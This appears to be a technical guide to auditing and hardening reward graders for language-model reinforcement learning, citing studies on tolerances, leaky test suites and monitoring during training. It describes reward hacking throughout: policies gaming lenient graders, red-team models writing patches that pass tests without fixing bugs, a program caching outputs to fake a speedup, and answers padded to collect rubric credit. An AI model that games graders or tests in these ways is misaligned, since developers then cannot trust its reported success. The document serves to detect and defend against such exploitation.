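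The size of the alteration matters when testing a numerical tolerance. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 tasks in which an agent must write a program that reproduces the behavior of existing software. To test the graders, they shifted numbers in the reference outputs by 0.5 to 10 times the tolerance. The graders accepted every shift up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every shift of 1.01 times or more. They also swapped in outputs that belonged to other inputs. After the researchers adjusted the graders, the graders rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones.

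The shifts show that the graders apply their tolerances correctly, but not whether the tolerances suit the tasks. Li and colleagues then froze the graders and tried 1,200 new cases. The graders accepted three of the 800 invalid outputs, including two circuit simulation values that were off by one unit but within the relative tolerance. They rejected six of the 400 valid outputs, all surfaces that the program had divided into a different mesh. A developer should therefore test the grader with values that would be wrong in the task, such as a count that is off by one, and set some cases aside until the grader is final.

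The same method can reveal loose limits in other scientific graders. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) scaled, shuffled and corrupted the reference outputs of 40 science tasks. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One accepted a map after Rajan multiplied its values by 1.34, and another checked so little of each table that "not a number" could replace the main results. Language models that attacked these tasks didn't exploit any of the five graders, so this simpler test is still needed even when a capable model has attacked the grader.

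An agent's work may be graded against a reference series of actions. *Gaia2* tested its grader by changing reference actions in ways known to keep the result valid or make it invalid, then checking the grader's verdicts. The paper warns that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what real agents do.

They therefore also labeled 450 real attempts by hand. Of the attempts that the grader accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of all correct attempts. For a language model that judged each attempt in a single prompt, the figures were 53% and 83%. These figures and the overall agreement rates imply a Youden's J of about 0.95 for the grader and 0.5 for the language model alone.

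### Generating wrong outputs automatically

Writing alterations by hand is slow. Programmers have long generated test inputs automatically and fed them to software in large numbers, a method called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders for math answers, function calls and short programs. Ray's program generates outputs, most of them wrong, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a function that handles only the visible tests. It then runs a lenient and a strict grader on each output and records where they disagree.

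The lenient graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong math answers, 86.9% of the wrong function calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. Ray deliberately put bugs into the lenient graders and chose mutations to match them, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are.

The more useful result is how much each repair helped. For math, Ray added the checks one at a time:

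| Math grader | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first number in the output | 100 of 120 |
| Requires a marked final answer | 28 of 120 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 |
| Also uses a tight numerical tolerance | 0 of 120 |

Almost a quarter of the wrong answers passed only because of the loose tolerance. For function calls, checking argument values helped most, reducing the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500.

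Ray also kept the outputs that only the lenient grader accepted and mutated them again. After one round, every output in the new set passed the lenient grader and failed the strict one, up from about half for math. In a separate test with a fixed pool of answer templates, random search found an accepted wrong math answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A policy that samples thousands of outputs would easily find gaps this large.

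Ray also ran the generated cases through existing software. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer, which some developers would allow. A standard validator for function calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can detect errors.

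This method misses a wrong output if the strict grader accepts it too, because the two graders' records then agree. The generated outputs may also be very different from those the model produces when it trains on the grader.

### Sampling the untrained model

A sample from the model itself shows which wrong outputs it already produces. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each model before training and ran them on both the small and the large test suite. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the large suite among those that pass the small one.

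This measure predicted which tasks would later produce false positives. Across 216 tasks, leakiness before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the large suite during training, and 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the large suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Training on the small suite caused no measurable loss in ability, so the measure predicted where false positives occurred but not how much harm they did.

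Sixteen samples are too few for hard tasks, because only samples that pass the small suite provide information about leakiness. In each of the three model families, one task had a measured leakiness of zero, yet more than half of its rewarded programs later failed the large suite. Only one to four of the 16 samples for these tasks had passed the small suite. If $n$ samples pass and none turns out to be wrong, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the leakiness is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

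| Passing samples, none wrong | Leakiness could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 21% |
| 72 | 5% |

Sampling each task until enough outputs have passed is better than drawing a fixed number. Someone also has to read some of the flagged outputs, since only about half of those in Zhang's training runs were wrong.

Many tasks have no larger test suite to serve as the strict check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with SWE-Gym, a training set in which agents fix reported problems in real software. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they sampled a 9-billion-parameter model eight times per task and had two language models judge each distinct patch that passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed that the patch had broken something. The script had to give the same output with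 the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the patch.

By this rule, 26.1% of the 1,854 passing patches were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the rule can't detect a fix that is merely incomplete, and at least one of the two models did not approve another 37.3%.

The same audit looked for tests that reject correct fixes. The two language models wrote fixes that followed the problem report but differed from the reference. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, the tests rejected a reasonable fix. One test called a private function that wasn't in the report. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved, so the grader may be the reason a task gets no passing samples.

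Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed these tasks and trained on the rest. On two other benchmarks, the resulting models scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than models trained on the original tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. In these 80-step runs, fixing false negatives helped more than removing some of the false positives.

### Having a capable model attack the grader

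An untrained model rarely tries to pass a test without solving the task, so its samples may not reveal exploits that a deliberate search would find. Rajan gave Claude models a problem report, the tests and the start of the correct patch, and asked for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Rajan ran the patches and counted one as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the correct patch.

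| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the exploit fails on an input from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some papers quote a range of 25 to 28.5% from the first version of this audit, which covered SWE-bench Verified and the training set R2E-Gym. Rajan has since lowered the SWE-bench figure from 28.6% to 22.4%, because in three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable, the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix. For R2E-Gym, the corrected count is two to four of 16 tasks. Comparing each exploit with the correct patch is especially important when the attacker hasn't seen that patch, because 31% of the passing "exploits" in those runs were the correct fix.

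The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, since a patch can differ from the reference on other inputs and still be a valid solution. Even by this measure, the stronger attacker more than doubled the rate with the same tests. A result such as "22% of tasks are exploitable" is therefore meaningful only if the attacker is named.

An attack also shows what a grader would accept, which may be far from what models usually submit. Rajan examined 873 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference, and that had been used to train another agent. A language model judged 6.9% of them wrong.

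### Checking the repairs

A test added to reject an exploit may also reject correct solutions. Of the tests that a language model wrote for Rajan, 61.9% failed on the correct patch. In a run without a check against the correct patch, another language model judged that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been fixed, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one had been.

A new test should therefore pass the reference solution and fail the exploit when run on both. *Multi-step SWE* used this check while building its benchmark. In one of the developers' own attacks, a program stored its earlier outputs and appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The developers then changed the grader to alter the inputs on every timed call.

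A test can accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in an automatic repair process. They moved each grader to a separate environment that the agent can't modify, then had a weaker model repeatedly attack the grader and repair the flaws it found. A repair had to pass a review, accept all the known correct solutions, and let a fresh attempt at the task succeed. Only the fresh attempt revealed that one repair blocked a new correct solution, because the repair had accepted all 11 known solutions to that task.

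They then had stronger models attack 102 command-line tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Graders | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with the grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, without checking the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without the checks on repairs, fewer attacks succeeded, but about a fifth of the honest attempts that would otherwise have passed also failed. A drop in successful attacks can therefore mean that the grader has become too strict. The separate environment alone cut the success rate of attacks from 69.9% to 30.1%, so much of the improvement came from preventing tampering and doesn't show how well the process removes slack.

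### Why a clean audit is not proof

All these tests use outputs that exist before training. If 3,000 passing outputs from the untrained model are all correct, the formula above puts the share of wrong passes below about 0.12%. That limit applies only to the untrained model, because training changes which outputs are common.

How long an audit remains useful depends on how much the model changes. Zhang's measurements remained accurate for 400 steps, but the models improved by only a few points over those steps. A policy that improves greatly may become more like Rajan's stronger attacker, which found exploits in tasks where the weaker one had failed. It may also find a kind of output that the tests left out, as the agent trained on the *Gaia2* grader did. The strict grader is therefore still needed during training to check the policy's actual outputs.

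## Choosing the tolerance

Tests on sample outputs show what a tolerance accepts, but its width should depend on what the output is for. A designer should therefore set the limit based on the task before deciding how the reward varies within it. A limit chosen to produce a certain acceptance rate would depend on the mistakes the current model happens to make.

### The largest error that does no harm

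The tolerance should be the largest error that makes no difference to whoever uses the output. For a click, that is the distance to the edge of the button, and for a count it is zero.

Sometimes no tolerance can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a clinic rounds doses to the nearest 5 mg. Answers of 62.4 and 62.6 mg lead to different doses, 60 and 65 mg, while 62.6 and 67.4 mg lead to the same one. The grader should round both the agent's answer and the reference answer, then compare the doses.

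If later steps use the output, the tolerance has to be smaller because errors can add up, as they do across the layers of a neural network.

The accuracy of the reference sets a lower bound on the tolerance. If two careful people read the same chart bar as 41 and 42, a tolerance of 0.5 rejects one of the readings. If the task can't allow an error of 1, it needs a better reference.

### Equivalent forms before a wider limit

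Widening the numerical tolerance doesn't help when a grader rejects correct answers because of their form. Gupta and Joshi report that the method used to extract the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

Normalization is safe only if it never merges answers with different meanings. Removing the percent sign makes "5%" equal to "5", which is right if the question asks for a percentage and wrong by a factor of 100 if it asks for a fraction. Converting to lowercase is harmless for city names but not for passwords.

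A second grader can then examine the outputs that the first one rejects. *TinyV* did this with a small language model, which made each training step about 6% slower. Because this second check can only add acceptances, it may also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report how many. If the first grader produces a score, it can accept outputs above a high threshold, reject those below a low one, and send only those in between to the second grader, which uses more compute.

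### Scale and direction

The choice between an absolute and a relative tolerance should depend on the source of the harmless error. An absolute tolerance suits errors of a fixed size, such as those from rounding to one decimal place. A relative tolerance suits errors that grow with the quantity, such as those from an instrument accurate to 1% of its reading.

Other tasks need a separate limit for each item. The error in reading a chart depends on its axis, so 1% of the axis range is a better limit than 1% of the value. On an axis from 95 to 100, the range-based limit allows an error of 0.05 instead of almost 1. Storing a limit with every item takes work, but it lets one grader handle both years and bar heights.

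A rule can also accept more error in one direction than the other without anyone intending it. For example, a grader that cuts off the decimals before comparing accepts 3.99 for a reference of 3 but rejects 2.99. A designer can check for this by grading pairs of answers equally far above and below the reference. If the verdicts differ, an imprecise policy may score better by aiming too high or too low. In the arithmetic experiments, tolerances that rewarded this did more harm than symmetric ones.

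An asymmetric tolerance is correct if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. For example, an estimate of how much weight a shelf can hold can safely be 5% too low, but not 5% too high.

### Step, slope or stages

| Shape of the reward | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Step: full reward inside the limit, none outside | Misses never earn a reward | No signal when all rollouts fall on the same side |
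| Smooth decay: the reward falls with distance | Ranks rollouts that a step treats alike | Rewards precision that the task may not need |
| Staged credit: a reward for each intermediate result | Gives a weak policy something to learn from | The policy may reach a stage without attempting the task |

A step is a sensible default when the task sets the limit. Every answer within that limit is good enough, so giving them all the same score does no harm.

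A decaying reward makes sense if the user benefits from extra accuracy, or if a weak policy would otherwise miss the tolerance on every rollout. A cautious version gives at least 1 for any answer within the tolerance and less than 1 for any other, so an answer outside the tolerance never outscores one within it.

When a grader gives credit in stages, each stage needs to be hard to reach without attempting the task. In the experiments with Lua programs, the credit for running without an error did not meet this requirement, because a program that only printed "0" could earn it.

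### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning, can go wrong even when each reward looks reasonable. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ of the task a potential $\Phi(s)$, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

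$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0$ to $s_n$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each move subtracts what the previous one added. If the potential at the end of the attempt is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start by the same constant. The policies therefore keep their ranking, and riding in circles earns nothing extra.

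*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate or changes during training, as long as attempts of finite length end with a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

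In an invented example, an agent has to open a menu, open the right settings page and flip a switch. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the menu is open and 0.6 on the right page, and $\gamma$ is 1. The last column shows the agent's reward under ordinary partial credit, which gives 0.3 or 0.6 for the stage it has reached when it stops.

| Attempt | Shaping rewards | Reward for the task | Total with shaping | Total with partial credit |
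|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the switch | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops on the right page | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Opens and closes the menu, then stops | +0.3, −0.3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit on a final answer has the same effect as a final potential above zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return. Shaping that keeps the guarantee therefore can't favor a near miss over an answer that is far off.

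Partial credit can, so the best policy may be one that settles for a near miss.

The benefit of potential-based shaping is faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting with better estimates.

However, potential-based shaping has no effect with GRPO in its usual form. GRPO gives each rollout one total reward, and all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt. Shaping therefore adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can only help if the training algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

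Shaping also doesn't fix a lenient final check. If that check accepts near misses, the guarantee preserves whichever policy is best under it, even one that exploits the leniency.

### What strictness costs

A strict grader rejects some correct outputs, and each rejection removes a success the policy could have learned from. This matters most on hard tasks, where successes are rare. The table gives the share of eight-rollout groups that contain at least one accepted correct rollout.

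| Correct rollouts | No correct output rejected | Half of the correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |

Real graders may also err more often on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader, working without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

False negatives can slow learning and also lower the final score. In the survey's figures for *TinyV*, the average score was 51.8 after training with a rule-based grader and 54.5 after training with the grader's false negatives repaired.

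A false negative does less harm if the policy can learn to avoid it. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to put their answers in the box that the math-verify library looks for. A strict format therefore does little harm if the prompt states it and the model can follow it.

### Precision or Youden's J

A grader's precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. The cutoff with the highest precision can differ from the one with the highest J. In this invented example, a designer tries three text-similarity cutoffs on 100 correct and 300 wrong outputs.

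| Cutoff | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 of 100 | 3 of 300 | 96% | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 96 of 100 | 15 of 300 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 98 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 62% | 0.78 |

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) originally advised developers to increase a grader's precision even if it then rejects more correct outputs. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on short Python problems, using language models to predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. They then measured the average share of tests the trained model passed on 90 other problems.

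| Training grader | Best score |
|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.901 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

Both language models recognized more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one also marked many failures as passes. The smaller model was almost certainly worse on both precision and J, so this comparison doesn't show that precision matters more. Each model also graded only one training run.

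A later version of the paper reports 25 runs with different combinations of error rates and supports the original advice less strongly. In these runs, one random draw decided whether all the failed tests in a group would count as passed, and a second decided whether all the passed tests would count as failed. If only one of these errors occurred, every properly formatted program in the group got the same reward, so training couldn't favor correct programs over wrong ones. The two errors had the same effect by design, and Plesner and colleagues conclude that the runs don't establish a general preference for precision.

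Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early in training. They also warn that false positives are especially dangerous, since their model did worse with false positives than with false negatives at the same J.

But their theory predicts that false negatives are more harmful late in training. The remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only $1/t$ with them, where $t$ is the training time. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without false negatives, that standard deviation approaches zero as the policy approaches perfection, which strengthens the updates.

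If two graders have the same J, but one makes only false positives and the other only false negatives, the formula predicts that the false positives slow learning more while the model's accuracy is below 50%. Above 50%, the false negatives slow it more. Rad and colleagues' model never solved more than about 21% of the test problems, so their experiment probably covers mainly the early phase, when accuracy is below 50%.

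Gupta and Joshi list the choice between precision and J as an open disagreement. The theory behind J assumes that the policy can't learn to produce the outputs a grader misjudges, but it often can learn to produce the false positives that a tolerance allows. It therefore makes sense to remove these learnable false positives first, then choose the limit with the highest J. In the example above, if most of the 15 wrong outputs accepted at 0.85 were names off by a letter, that could mean requiring names to match exactly.

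Random errors need less attention. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for whole groups at random, a rate of 15% lowered the best score by 0.8 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 1.0. At 30% the loss was 2.1 points, and at 40% it was 8.3. Reversing the results separately for each program or test was more harmful, with losses of 3.0 to 4.7 points at a rate of only 10%.

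### How J can change under a fixed rule

J, the share of correct outputs a grader accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts, falls when a policy's remaining errors move inside the tolerance. It can become negative if the grader also rejects some correct outputs. In an invented example, a rule accepts 98% of correct outputs and, before training, 10% of wrong ones. If training turns every remaining error into a near miss that the rule accepts, J falls from 0.88 to −0.02.

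| Stage | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 0.88 | 81% |
| Midway | 60% | 50% | 0.48 | 75% |
| Late | 90% | 100% | −0.02 | 90% |

Precision is higher at the end of training than at the start because the policy makes fewer errors. A designer who watched only precision would think the grader had improved, even though it could no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

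The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong outputs, $J/\sigma$, falls from +1.83 to −0.15. Training now slightly favors near misses, because the rule still rejects 2% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones. Better normalization could raise $J$ to zero at most. Only a tighter limit or a different check would make $J$ positive again.

### Tightening the limit as the model improves

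A designer can start with a loose limit, which gives a weak policy more successes, and tighten it later. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a random target. The arm earned a reward of 0 within a set distance of the target and −1 elsewhere. It trained with limits of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 but was always tested at 0.02.

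They compared three ways of setting the limit, with ten runs each:

- always 0.02;
- one of the four limits at random for each attempt;
- more often the limits at which the arm's success rate was changing fastest.

Random limits worked better than always using the strictest one, even though only a quarter of the attempts then used 0.02. The third method learned faster still and ended with the most accurate arm. If $c_i$ is the recent change in the success rate at limit $i$, this method chose that limit with probability

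$$P_i = \frac{c_i^4}{\sum_k c_k^4}$$

A limit at which success was changing twice as fast was therefore 16 times as likely to be chosen. The method favored loose limits for about the first 150,000 steps and eventually used the strictest almost exclusively, although nobody had programmed that order. Because $c_i$ does not depend on the direction of the change, the arm also practiced more at limits where it was getting worse.

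The arm's input included the tolerance for each attempt. Otherwise, the same position could have counted as a success in one attempt and a failure in another, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. For a language model, the prompt could state the tolerance, for example by asking for an answer within 1%.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) instead used a cooling function to tighten the limit continuously while training a UR5e robot arm. In both papers the agent had to move an arm to a point, and an attempt that meets a strict limit also meets every looser one. Learning to get close may prepare an agent less well for exactness in other tasks, such as those where it can estimate a count instead of counting. Fournier and colleagues warn that a reward based on distance can mislead if two nearby targets require very different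 movements.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a policy trained with a perfect grader learns fastest from a task it solves half the time, and only about a fifth as fast from one it solves 90% of the time. A designer could therefore tighten the tolerance by setting the next limit near the median error of recent rollouts, but never below what the task needs. If the median error is 3%, a limit of 3% accepts about half of the rollouts. Requiring exact answers immediately could leave most groups of rollouts without a success.

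The last part of training should use the task's own limit. Under any looser one, the policy still earns rewards for slack.

### Reporting results at several tolerances

Errors that training only moved inside the limit can go unnoticed when a model is scored at its training tolerance. In an invented example, two models trained with a 5% tolerance end with the same score at 5%.

| | Exact | Within 1% | Within 5% |
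|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Model A after training | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Model B after training | 12% | 35% | 80% |

At least one tolerance in the report should be stricter than the one used in training. For clicks, this could mean using the element's box instead of a radius. For code, it could mean using a larger test suite.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and the final model's score alongside the best model's. The final and best scores can be far apart. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with real tests, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at an average of 0.658 and ended at 0.505.

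### Checklist

1. Take the limit from the task, and check that the reference is accurate enough for it.
2. Normalize equivalent answers before widening the limit.
3. Choose an absolute, relative or per-item scale, and test it on very small and very large values.
4. Grade equal errors above and below the reference.
5. Use a step unless extra accuracy is useful or successes are too rare.
6. Make sure that no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one.
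7. Remove false positives that the policy could learn to produce, then compare limits by J.
8. Measure J again on new outputs as the policy changes.
9. If training starts with a looser limit, return to the task's own limit before it ends.
10. Report scores at several tolerances, including one stricter than the training tolerance.

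## Detecting exploitation during training and repairing the grader

Reported reward rises both when a policy improves and when it exploits its grader, so developers need a second measure to tell the two apart. Testing the grader before training can't replace that measure, because the policy's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's.

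### Plotting two rewards

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to run a strict grader on a sample of rollouts at regular intervals and plot its average reward beside the training grader's. If both rise, the policy is improving. If the strict reward levels off while the training reward keeps rising, the policy is probably gaining reward from the training grader's tolerance. If the strict reward falls, training is making the policy worse.

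A strict grader may be slow or expensive, but it only has to grade a sample of rollouts. Suppose 10% of rollouts pass the training grader and fail the strict one. A random sample of 100 estimates that share with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a sample of 400 with 1.5 points. Sampling one rollout per group is best, because grading errors on the same task tend to be correlated. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight. At that correlation, 400 rollouts from 50 complete groups give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

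A developer can also sample accepted and rejected outputs separately. If the training grader accepts a share $p$ of the rollouts, and the strict grader passes a share $P$ of those and a share $m$ of the rest, the estimated true reward is

$$\hat{R}^* = pP + (1-p)\,m$$

With $p$ at 80%, $P$ at 75% and $m$ at 10%, the estimate is 0.62. The second term counts correct outputs that the training grader rejects, which a check of accepted outputs alone would miss.

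The strict grader makes errors too, so someone should read a few of the disagreements before changing anything.

### A task with a known true reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features mattered. The true reward is mainly the F1 score of the features the model names.

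The researchers weakened this grader in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the results for 150 steps. The exact grader also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect the training. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start.

| What the training grader checks | Its own final reward | Final true reward | Other sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly which features mattered | 0.871 | 0.871 | |
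| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 | The model named more features |
| Whether the named features include the ones that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 | The model named more features |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal |

Random errors weakened the learning signal. A language model as judge did no harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

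In one late example, the model named eight features when three settled the decision. Its explanations didn't become unusually long, so a monitor for long answers would have missed the change. The number of features revealed the change because two of the graders didn't penalize extra ones. Developers should log quantities the grader doesn't measure as well as those it does.

Checking only whether the features were enough did harm in all ten repeat runs, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. Its size varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain why. The experiments used small models on one narrow kind of task.

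### Logging each part of the reward

A rising total score can hide a decline in one of its components. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight was for including specific content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% was for being correct and avoiding faults.

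| Criteria | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|
| Things to include | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness and things to avoid | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, the total rises by about 13 points and gives no hint of the small decline.

A stricter judge with the same criteria would have missed part of the problem. Three frontier models compared answers from before and after a medical training run that had used a strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

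When a grader gives partial credit, separate logs can also reveal early that a model is collecting the credit for a clean run by printing constants, as in the experiment with Lua programs.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what share of newly credited criteria is wrong. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 for a new credit and $W_k$ is 1 when all three models reject it, the exploitation rate is

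$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k W_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An audit before training would have looked less alarming, since only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers were false positives. New credits are more informative because they show what training is currently reinforcing. But a judge whose verdicts vary at random also produces new credits, many of them wrong, so the trend in $E$ is more useful than its level.

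The three models on the panel may share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges make such similar errors that together they are worth only about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran training only once in each setting, although larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

The kinds of mistakes the judges made hardly changed during training. The judges wrongly credited answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of the wrong credits), left a required point unstated (35%) or said something merely related (29%). The policy trained with the weak judge could produce more of the errors that judge already accepted, so it didn't need to find a new exploit.

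Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the criteria. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

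A gap close to zero means the policy answers much as it would if it were shown the criteria. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the judge's reward kept rising until about the end of training. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training. The method needs written criteria, so it doesn't apply to a plain numerical tolerance.

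### How close accepted outputs lie to the limit

A grader with a tolerance already calculates how far each output is from the reference, and then usually keeps only the verdict. Storing the distance costs almost nothing. For an error $e$ and a tolerance $\tau$, the useful figure is

$$u = \frac{e}{\tau}$$

which is 0 for an exact answer and 1 for an answer on the limit. No published study appears to have used this figure to monitor training, so what follows is a proposal.

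The developer samples the untrained model on the same tasks and compares its accepted outputs with those of the policy. In this invented example, three policies have drifted in different ways:

| Accepted outputs | Untrained model | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Up to half the limit | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Between half the limit and the limit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

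Policy A makes the same mixture of errors as the untrained model, which suggests that training has kept old errors without favoring them over exact answers. These errors can still become more common. For example, if the grader accepted 28% of rollouts before training and accepts 80% now, near misses have risen from 8% to 24% of all rollouts.

In policy B, near misses have replaced exact answers, as would happen if the policy had switched to an approximate method. The errors in policy C's outputs cluster near the tolerance limit, as expected when less accurate outputs earn more reward, for example when code is rewarded for speed.

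The log should also record the direction of each error, since a drift to one side may point to an uneven tolerance. For text, the equivalent measure is how far the similarity score is above the cutoff. There is no equivalent for a test suite that a program must pass completely.

The measure can't show which accepted outputs are wrong for the task. A click near the tolerance limit may still land on the button if the button is wide, so the developer also needs the strict grader.

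### Restating the problem

Some outputs pass only because they rely on incidental details of a task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) studies puzzles in which a model must find a logical rule that explains a set of examples. Suppose a puzzle shows ten trains, five heading east. The rule "trains with a red car head east" and a list of the names of the five eastbound trains may both label every train correctly. A grader that checks only the labels accepts both, although the list isn't a rule.

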